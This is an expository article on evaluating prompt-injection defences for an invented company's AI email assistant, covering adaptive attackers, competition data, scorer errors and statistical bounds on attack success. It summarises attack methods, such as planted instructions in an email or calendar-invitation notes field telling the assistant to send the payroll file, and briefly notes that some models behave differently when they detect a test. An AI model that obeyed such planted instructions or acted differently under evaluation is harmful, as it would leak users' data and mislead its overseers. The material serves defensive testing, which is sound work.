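The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company that added Spotlighting to this model and then reported a 0% attack success rate would have shown nothing about Spotlighting. The search attack results suggest that Spotlighting did help on this model, so the static test would have missed that benefit. PIGuard made the search attack harder on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system then completed about half as many ordinary tasks.

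Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. They also caution that their figures aren't comparable across defences, because they followed the original evaluation procedure for each one.

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

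Jain and colleagues scored the same 945 contests twice, so their results largely avoid the objection that the adaptive attackers in these studies were simply more skilled than whoever wrote the static attacks. When they counted only the first round, before the attacker had learned anything, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they counted all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The paper's abstract in the listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Success rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit computing costs, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

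### Human and automated attackers

An adaptive campaign can use people, programs or both. People seemed to have the advantage in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with the competition's participants on 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The authors point out that this comparison favours people, since many participants attempted each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the program, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse.

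By mid-2026, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had outperformed people on at least one set of tasks. When Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a large public competition held in late 2025, its success rate was far higher than the human participants'. Even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the participants when it wrote a single attack, and did better once it could try its attacks on the target. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

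The newest results from AI developers also show how quickly a set of human attacks loses its value. When OpenAI replayed the competition's successful attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked. GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. This test left out OpenAI's protections around the model, so attacks on the product may succeed less often. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model may resist GPT-Red better than it would resist an equally skilled attacker it wasn't trained against.

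Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a similar result. They note that attacks from the public competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Yet when they built an attacker from a group of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts so far, it could still reliably make models follow planted instructions. More capable attacking models succeeded more often. As in OpenAI's test, the researchers switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so neither result shows how often a complete product would fail. But both suggest that a model's resistance to older, human-written attacks is weak evidence that it will resist newer, automated ones.

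Most companies can't obtain these attackers. Kurakin and colleagues explain that most researchers don't release their code or attack models because they fear misuse, and that the only reproducible open-source attacker available had very little success even against older models. If the invented company ran only that tool and found nothing, the result would be stronger evidence that the tool is weak than that the email assistant is secure.

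A practical compromise is to give the two testers a capable general-purpose model, or preferably several, to draft and revise attacks under their direction. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model had, although the pooled results also came from three times as many attempts. The testers will still have to write some attacks themselves, because attacking models refuse to pursue certain strategies.

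Public competitions bring in far more people than a company could hire. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the full results of the competition that NIST describes, which also produced the attacks OpenAI replayed. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Claude Opus 4.5, participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

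An open competition is much better at finding weaknesses than at measuring a defence, because participants differ widely in skill and choose where to spend their effort. In one scenario of the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the organisers added a detector. The success rate probably rose because different people attacked the two versions, or because the same people had improved by the time they reached the second, not because the detector made the model weaker.

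Competitions have also become more frequent. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, held five more rounds between the first quarter and August of 2026. Gray Swan has since set up a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents running in the software they are deployed with, which should give a more realistic picture than attacks on a model alone.

The invented company could include attacks from such competitions in its static tests, if it can get them. It should prefer attacks that worked against strong models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

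### Testing the controls alone and together

Besides testing each control on its own, the testers should attack the complete system, where a single email has to get past several controls.

If the classifier misses 5% of hostile emails and the model follows 10% of the planted instructions it reads (both invented figures), the company can multiply the rates and conclude that 0.5% of attacks get past both only if emails that fool the classifier are no better or worse than other emails at steering the model. An email that reads like a routine office request might fool both, and Nasr and colleagues found that many of the attacks that got past detectors had no obviously harmful wording. But hiding an instruction well enough to fool the classifier might instead make the model less likely to follow it. Only a test of both controls together can settle the question, and the testers need feedback from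 both during the test.

Red teams should also report results separately for each kind of attack. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to prefer its original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario where the attacker forged an authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the attacker tried to extract a password. The combined result would therefore overstate how well the added paragraph protects secrets.

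A model that resists most attacks on its own can make it difficult to test the defences around it. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, attacked an agent built on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With no added defence, only one of 43 attacks succeeded, so the defences had little left to prevent. One defence used a second model to review every action. It did not improve security, and the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose to 11.5%. To find out whether such a control can stop attacks, testers have to place it around a weaker model or, as with the permission rule, send it the forbidden actions directly.

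### Attacking a system known to be breakable

If the testers spend ten days on the email assistant and get nothing past its controls, the controls may be strong or the testers may be poor. The company can find out which by having the testers use the same procedure on a known-vulnerable reference, a system that others have already broken.

Nasr and colleagues effectively did this when they ran their search attack without any added defence. It succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically after 13 tries. If adding a defence had then brought the success rate close to zero, they could have credited the defence, because the attack clearly worked without it.

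The company could use an early release of the assistant, with an older model and no classifier, as its reference. The reference shouldn't be so weak that any attack succeeds, since breaking it would prove little about the testers' skill. Ideally, the testers also shouldn't know which system they are attacking, or they may try harder on one of them. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the organisers hid the names of the models and didn't tell participants that some challenges included a defence.

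The company should decide in advance what it will do if the testers can't break the reference. It should treat such a campaign as no evidence that the controls work, then repeat it with better testers or tools. If the company waits to decide until it has seen a flattering result for the current release, it will be tempted to explain away the testers' failure.

### Checking the scorer by hand

A campaign can also go wrong in the test harness, the software and environment that deliver the attacks and score the results. Shaw audited one prompt injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 planted instructions never reached the agent. The harness still counted each one as an attack the agent had faced.

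The same benchmark recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, and the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. For another model, the success rate fell from a previously reported 62.8% to 0% in the corrected harness. Shaw is a single independent researcher and audited only one benchmark, so the size of these errors may not be typical. But any harness could contain them, and they are hard to notice because undelivered attacks lower the success rate while loose scoring raises it, so the combined result can look believable.

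For the email assistant, the testers should check the logs to confirm that each email reached the control under test. When they test the complete system, they should score each attack from the mail server's log. They should also run a batch of ordinary mail without attacks. If the scorer reports successful attacks in that batch, it is faulty.

Testers often use another language model to judge attacks whose outcome is text. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports 92% accuracy for its automated judge of jailbreaks. Successful attacks are often rare, and in that case even a judge this accurate can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge misclassifies 8% of the successes and 8% of the failures (invented figures). It would report about 97 successes, most of them false, and the apparent success rate would be 9.7% instead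 of 2%.

Scorers also miss successful attacks. Jain and colleagues describe a contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give out a password and then included it while explaining a technical point. A judge that only looked for a refusal would have marked this as a successful defence. Automated attackers may also learn to exploit the scorer instead of the system. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

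The invented company should have two people read every attack recorded as a success and a random sample of those recorded as failures. They should judge each case before they see the automatic score. If they read only the successes, the company would correct only the errors that make its controls look worse.

### Recording effort and failed attempts

The harness had saved only percentages, so Shaw couldn't recheck the benchmark's published figures from its reports. The company should keep the full text of every attempt, the system's version and settings, each control's verdict, and every action the assistant took, including recipients and attachments.

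The attack success rate depends on which failed attempts are counted. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The company's testers will overstate the success rate if they save only the emails they consider promising, and understate it if they quietly discard successes they consider unrealistic.

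Some runs will also fail for technical reasons. The company should report how many it excluded and why, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it removed inconvenient results. Jain and colleagues report excluding 838 of the 18,422 final contests in their open competition because the defender's software had failed.

An attack that worked once may not work again. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests three times each against the same model, and the attacks succeeded in 125 of 186 replays, or about 67%. Testers should resend each successful email and record how often it works. They should also record their working hours and the computing cost of any automated attacker. A person may spend an hour on an attempt that a program makes in seconds, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort.

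### Reporting results by attacker budget

Companies may object that the attackers in these studies are unrealistic. Few criminals would devote a research laboratory's computing power to one company's mailboxes, and few could see a classifier's verdict on every email. The objection is partly valid, because better information helps attackers. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

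But many of the successful attacks didn't take much effort. The same team's search attack was limited to 800 tries per case. Where it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Even the attacker with no knowledge of MELON succeeded in most cases.

The company doesn't have to choose one realistic attacker. It can report results for several budgets and let readers decide which attackers they are worried about. Wallace and colleagues similarly plot success against the number of times the attacker may query the target. The email assistant's campaign might produce these results (all invented):

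| Attacker | Distinct emails | Past the classifier | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of published attacks | 400 | 4 (1%) | 61st email |
| Program that sees each verdict | 400 | 24 (6%) | 38th email |
| Two testers who see each verdict | 200 | 20 (10%) | 12th email |

Across all 1,000 emails, 48 got past the classifier. That is 4.8%, just within the company's limit of 5%. But the fixed list, which makes up 40% of the emails, lowers the average. Among the 600 emails from attackers who could adapt, 44 got through, or 7.3%. Statistical analysis would have to show how firmly 600 related emails support that figure, but the company can't fairly report 4.8% as its result for a skilled attacker. It should have written down before the campaign that only adaptive attacks count towards the limit.

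## Calculating what a red-team result supports

In the invented company's campaign, adaptive attackers got 44 of 600 emails past the classifier, a rate of 7.3%. A second campaign would produce a different number, so the company needs to know which true success rates are consistent with its result. The calculation is easiest when no attack succeeds, which is also the result companies most want to publish.

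### What a clean result rules out

If testers make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who see 300 failures in 300 attempts can therefore rule out success rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

For other sample sizes, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 600 attack attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.5%, and if 3,000 all fail, it is 0.1%.

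The bound means that if the true rate were higher, a clean result would have happened less than one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero or just under the bound.

When some attempts succeed, statistical software can calculate an exact range, called the Clopper-Pearson interval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. For 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, so the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

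Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check the main results with a calculator.

### How often a weak system passes

The company can use the same formula before a test to calculate how often a weak system would pass, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If attacks of this kind succeed 0.1% of the time, a test of that size would find no successful attacks 59.4% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594).

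| True success rate | Clean after 250 attempts | After 520 | After 2,100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, testers need 299 independent attempts if the attack success rate that worries them is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Whether 0.1% should worry the invented company depends on how much hostile mail it gets. At 10,000 hostile emails a year (an invented figure), 0.1% would mean about ten successful attacks a year.

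### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

A clean result is good evidence only if a weak system would have been much less likely to produce it than a strong one. To put a number on this, the company picks a bad rate, p₁, that it couldn't accept and a rate, p₀, that it could. It then divides the probability of a clean result at the bad rate by the probability at the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

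A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Readers can multiply their pre-test odds that the system is bad by this ratio to get their odds after the test.

Kaur's main example compares a bad rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%. Passing 520 prompts is close to useless for telling these apart, because the bad system passes 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one about 77.1%, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the system was bad before the test should still think there is about a 44% chance afterwards. The same result is informative when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, because the ratio is then about 0.07 and the 50% falls to about 7%.

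A single success can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If a bad system has a 1% success rate and an acceptable one has 0.5%, testers should expect about five successes in 520 prompts from the bad system and between two and three from the acceptable one. Seeing only one therefore favours the acceptable rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favours the bad rate, but it is only 1.54 times as likely under that rate as under the acceptable one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the email assistant's permission rule, under which even one success is unacceptable.

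How small the ratio needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. In Kaur's example, a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. If the system is as likely to be bad as acceptable before the test, the regulator needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower. When the acceptable rate is half the bad rate, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean attempts for a bad rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The company should fix both rates before the test, because otherwise it could make any clean result look strong by choosing a very high bad rate.

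### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are not. If a tester starts with a poor idea and sends 100 emails refining it, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different tester or a fresh run of the attacking program, with no notes shared between trials.

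On this view, the 600 adaptive emails in the invented company's campaign amount to two trials, one by the program and one by the pair of testers. If the emails had been independent, the 44 successes (7.3%) would have a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 9.7%, and the company would have to conclude that the classifier exceeds its 5% limit. But the successes may be variations on three or four ideas, so the true range is wider, and two trials are too few to estimate how wide. Even so, the company has to show that the rate is at most 5%, and an uncertain result above 5% doesn't do that.

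The same problem affects public challenges, such as one in June 2026 in which an AI assistant withstood about 6,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.05%, yet the software developer Willison (2026) still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. His caution is justified, since thousands of attempts with similar tricks provide little evidence about how the system would handle a better one.

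A campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates weak systems from strong ones. The likelihood ratio works as before, except that p₁ and p₀ become the probabilities that a campaign breaks a weak system and a strong one. Kaur gives three illustrations, with figures chosen to show the principle rather than measured on any real procedure:

- If a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this, at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05% used above.
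- If it breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, even five clean campaigns give a ratio of only 0.13.
- If it breaks 90% of both, a clean campaign is no evidence at all, however skilled the testers are.

A high attack success rate is weak evidence that a red team tests well, because the company also needs to know how often the team's attacks fail against a system that should pass.

Attacking a known-vulnerable reference lets the company estimate how often its testers break weak systems. Suppose they run five separate campaigns against the reference and break it every time (invented figures). That result supports a 95% lower bound of only 55% on the break rate (0.05 to the power of one fifth). If the company also assumes that the testers would break a strong system at most 10% of the time, one clean campaign against the current release gives a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 0.5. That halves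 the odds that the release is weak, a useful reduction but a much smaller one than in Kaur's first illustration.

Without the reference, the company couldn't calculate even this. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such references but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The rate for strong systems is harder to obtain, because it requires a system that everyone accepts as secure enough. Kaur therefore assumes a high value, which understates the evidence. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so the rate measured on the reference could overstate how well the procedures work.

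### Emails from the same template

The company also runs a cheaper test before each release. Engineers write 24 templates, such as a fake query about an invoice, and fill in each one 25 ways to make 600 emails. In the latest run, none of the emails leads the assistant to try to send a file (all figures invented). The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the attack success rate.

Emails from one template share most of their wording, though, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the emails in a template are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The design effect turns it into a discount on the sample size, with m as the number of emails per template:

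design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 600 emails then provide about as much information as 176 independent ones (600 ÷ 3.4), and the rule of three gives a rough upper bound of 1.7%, more than three times the nominal 0.5%.

Kaur calls this a first-order approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate differ from template to template. For this test, with the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.0%. The choice of method matters less than the correlation:

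| Assumption about the 600 emails | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.5% |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | about 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.1, design effect | about 1.7% |
| ρ = 1, so each template counts once | about 12% |

A clean run can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no successes to check for clustering. The company can estimate ρ by sending the same 600 emails to the known-vulnerable reference. If most of the successes there come from two or three templates, the correlation is high and the company should use a more pessimistic bound.

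For the next release, the engineers could lower the bound more effectively by writing more templates than by filling in the old ones more often. With 100 templates and six emails from each, the total stays at 600, but the design effect falls to 1.5 and the rough bound to 0.75%.

Even a well-adjusted bound covers only emails like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the prompts on the lists resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur points out that the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the lists are from real attacks.

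### What happens when attackers retry

The company's nominal bound of 0.5% is much less reassuring when attackers can retry. At that rate, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old model, using no jailbreak and no changes to the wording. When the model answered each request once, an automated judge found no successes. When the model answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at 42%. Nobody has independently validated the judge for this task, but testing each request once clearly missed most of the requests that could succeed.

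The retry formula fails when attempts are not independent or not equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's Claude models provide several examples. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without added safeguards.

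| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, most likely because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. For example, two assistants could each have an average attack success rate of 0.5% across 100 scenarios (invented figures). If the rate is 0.5% in every scenario for the first assistant, 200 tries per scenario would give the attacker at least one success in about 63 of the 100 scenarios. If attacks on the second assistant work half the time in one scenario and never in the other 99, the attacker would succeed in only that one scenario, however many tries they make.

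The formula therefore gives the worst case for an attacker who only repeats the same attempts. The second assistant isn't necessarily safer in practice, because an attacker who discovers the weak scenario will get through within a few tries. The company should report the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

Attackers who learn from their failed attempts, like those in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, can also do better than the formula predicts.

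Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to extrapolate for attackers who don't learn from earlier attempts. They let the success rate vary between requests, fit that variation to 100 attempts per request, and predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

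In their model, once the number of attempts is large, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. The Decoder gives a success rate of 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, so 66.4% of attacks had failed after ten attempts and 37% after 100. If the pattern continued, about 21% would still fail after 1,000, for a success rate of about 79%. This is only an illustration, since the attackers in that benchmark may have learned from earlier attempts.

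### When two success rates can be compared

The company will also want to know whether a new release is safer than the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

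Their main example of a failed comparison is a published claim that one jailbreak method, with a success rate of 0.89, is more effective than another, with 0.31. For the first method, the researchers who made the claim generated 392 answers to each request (eight at each of 49 settings), picked the most promising one and scored the attack on that answer. For the second, they generated one answer per request. A method that succeeds in 1% of answers would produce at least one success in 392 answers about 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

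Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing how many answers each attack could use. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers, while one that uses a fictional story succeeded 32% of the time with only one. When both were allowed at most five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

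Validity, the second condition, depends partly on the test inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activities from one study's list of supposedly forbidden requests and found only one that the model clearly could not have answered without breaking the developer's policy. A high success rate on such a list mostly shows that the model answers permitted questions.

Scoring errors can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. In another of their examples, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes, so one system appears to have a success rate of 60% and the other 46%. The relationship is simple:

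measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the company knows how often its scorer makes each kind of mistake, it can calculate the true success rate from the reported one. The judge in the earlier invented example was wrong about 8% of successes and 8% of failures, so the correction turns the reported 9.7% back into the true 2%. However, a small error in the assumed mistake rates can change the result a lot. If the company believed that the judge counted 7% of failures as successes, it would calculate a true rate of about 3.2%, and at 9% it would get 0.8%.

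Some scorers are much worse than this. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu. A scorer that checked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a model that judged the content counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Even figures for a single model may not be comparable. Schneier quotes a 0.5% success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.8, but VentureBeat reports 7.03% for single attempts by an adaptive attacker against the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

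To compare two releases of the email assistant, the company needs many attempts on each, with the same kind of attacker, budget, trial unit and scorer. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 independent prompts per version. With 520 prompts per version, the chance is only about 23%. The company may well have enough data to put an upper bound on each release's rate but not enough to say which release is better.

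### Success by attacker effort

A success rate at one budget doesn't show how quickly a system breaks. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Instead of months, the paper counts the strategies an attacker tries before the first success.

In one study, a language model writes each strategy, which consists of an innocent-looking persona and a series of small steps towards a harmful goal. A second model follows the strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns with an AI agent, adapting to the agent's replies. If the strategy fails, the second model tries the next one, up to ten in total. The researchers used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 cases. They plotted the share of cases in which an attack had succeeded after one strategy,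 after two, and so on. This plot is a discovery curve, and a steep one means that attacks tend to succeed within the first few strategies.

Attackers who tried up to ten strategies in English succeeded in about 85% of cases against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from 2025. The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. GPT-5.1 scored 24.3 out of 100 with a single direct request, 29.7 with up to five strategies and 34.1 with up to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0, 28.0 and 32.3. A test that stopped at five strategies would therefore have scored both models about four points lower than one that continued to ten.

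They estimate the curve with the Kaplan-Meier method, which is useful when testers abandon some cases before using the full budget. At each step, the method takes the cases still in the test, works out the share that survives, and multiplies it by the share that had survived up to then. Suppose the invented company's testers pursue 20 different files, and after the first strategy they run out of time for three of them (all figures invented):

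| Strategy | Files still in the test | First successes | Surviving share | Discovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 = 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 90% × 12/15 = 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 72% × 11/12 = 66% | 34% |

A simple count would give 6 successes out of 20, or 30%, because it treats the three abandoned files as having withstood all three strategies. Kaplan-Meier assumes that testers would have obtained them at the same rate as the files they kept trying to get. That is reasonable if the testers dropped the three files for lack of time, but not if they dropped the ones that looked hardest to get. In the study by Talokar and colleagues, every case ran until the attack succeeded or used up the budget, so a simple count would have produced the same curve.

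The researchers summarise a curve by adding up its heights, and they call the sum the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. In this example it is 0.72 (0.10 + 0.28 + 0.34). If two systems end at the same success rate, the one that broke earlier has the higher sum.

A discovery curve describes one kind of attacker. When Talokar and colleagues used a weaker model to write the strategies, the average task score fell from about 70% to 59%, whereas weaker models in the other roles made little difference. A curve that levels off may only mean that this attacker cannot find more kinds of attack. Estimating how many kinds remain undiscovered requires other methods.

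Their confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats the 176 cases as independent although they come from 44 tasks. If the correlation between results for different wordings of the same task were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the cases would provide about as much information as 70 independent ones. The invented company would have the same problem if several of its 20 files were in one mailbox, so its testers should record where each file was. They should also record which strategy first succeeded and why they stopped.

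## Turning past attacks into a regression suite

In the invented company's campaign, 44 adaptive emails got past the classifier. After engineers fix the weaknesses that let them through, the company needs to know whether each fix works and whether it still works after the next update. A regression suite can check both with little effort if the engineers build the tests well and set a sensible rule for passing them.

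### From a finding to a test

One example is the calendar invitation that got past the filter in March (all details and figures for the email assistant are again invented). It contained a logo, a long agenda in French and, in the notes field, an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address.

Engineers first reduce the attack to the parts it needs to work. They remove one element at a time and send each shortened version several times. Removing the logo and the French makes no difference. The short invitation that remains exposes two failures, each of which needs its own test: the filter never scanned the notes field, and the model followed the instruction there.

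The engineers then write down an outcome that a program can check, rather than one that is open to argument, such as "the assistant responds safely." The filter's test passes if its log records the notes field as suspicious, and the model's test passes if the tool-call log contains no attempt to send a file.

A test with only the original wording would pass as soon as someone put that wording on a blocklist, so the engineers add variants. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor generates variants to retrain the filter it sells, and the same method could produce tests. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new kind of jailbreak, and a language model infers the rules used to write them, such as using archaic vocabulary to disguise a request in classical Chinese. The system then applies those rules to ordinary requests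 that staff have already labelled harmful or harmless. Without the harmless ones, a filter could score perfectly by blocking everything in classical Chinese. The email assistant's suite likewise needs harmless invitations with notes such as "please send the slides to everyone attending".

The engineers who build the repair should see only some of the variants, and someone else should keep the rest to test the finished repair. The hidden variants should differ in kind from the visible ones, because a repair that fits one template will usually stop every email from that template. For example, the company could show the engineers invitations and hide shared documents and contact cards that carry the same instruction. Once the engineers have studied a hidden variant that got past the repair, the company has to replace it.

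The record for each test lists the version on which the attack worked, that version's settings and how often the attack worked, for example 14 times in 20. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that engineers need at least a log of the random elements to reproduce a failure. Engineers should also run the finished test on the version where the attack worked. If that version passes, the test doesn't detect the failure that prompted it.

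Engineers rerun the suite whenever they change the model, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a tool, the filter or the data that the assistant retrieves. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) similarly calls for new tests after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A weekly run would also help catch unannounced changes.

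### Benchmarking and its limits

The PCAOB allows financial auditors to use a strategy called benchmarking for automated controls, unrelated to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare models. The strategy relies on software not being prone to human carelessness. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can skip that test and still conclude that the control works, on two conditions. The company's general IT controls, which govern who can change or use its programs and how its computers run, must keep passing their own tests. The auditor must also confirm that the control is the same as it was at the baseline.

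The email assistant's permission rule suits this strategy because it is ordinary code, so engineers can compare the current code with the version they tested. They also have to check what the code depends on. The permission rule depends on its approved list, just as the interest-calculating program in the PCAOB's example depends on a table of rates.

The model is a poor candidate for benchmarking. According to the PCAOB, benchmarking works especially well for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for instance because the supplier doesn't let customers modify the code. But a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change it without the customer doing anything. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. The invented company should ask its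 supplier for a fixed version and notice of changes, although it still has to take the supplier's word that nothing changed.

Random variation in a model's output undermines the strategy even if the model stays the same. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how computers round numbers and process requests in groups.

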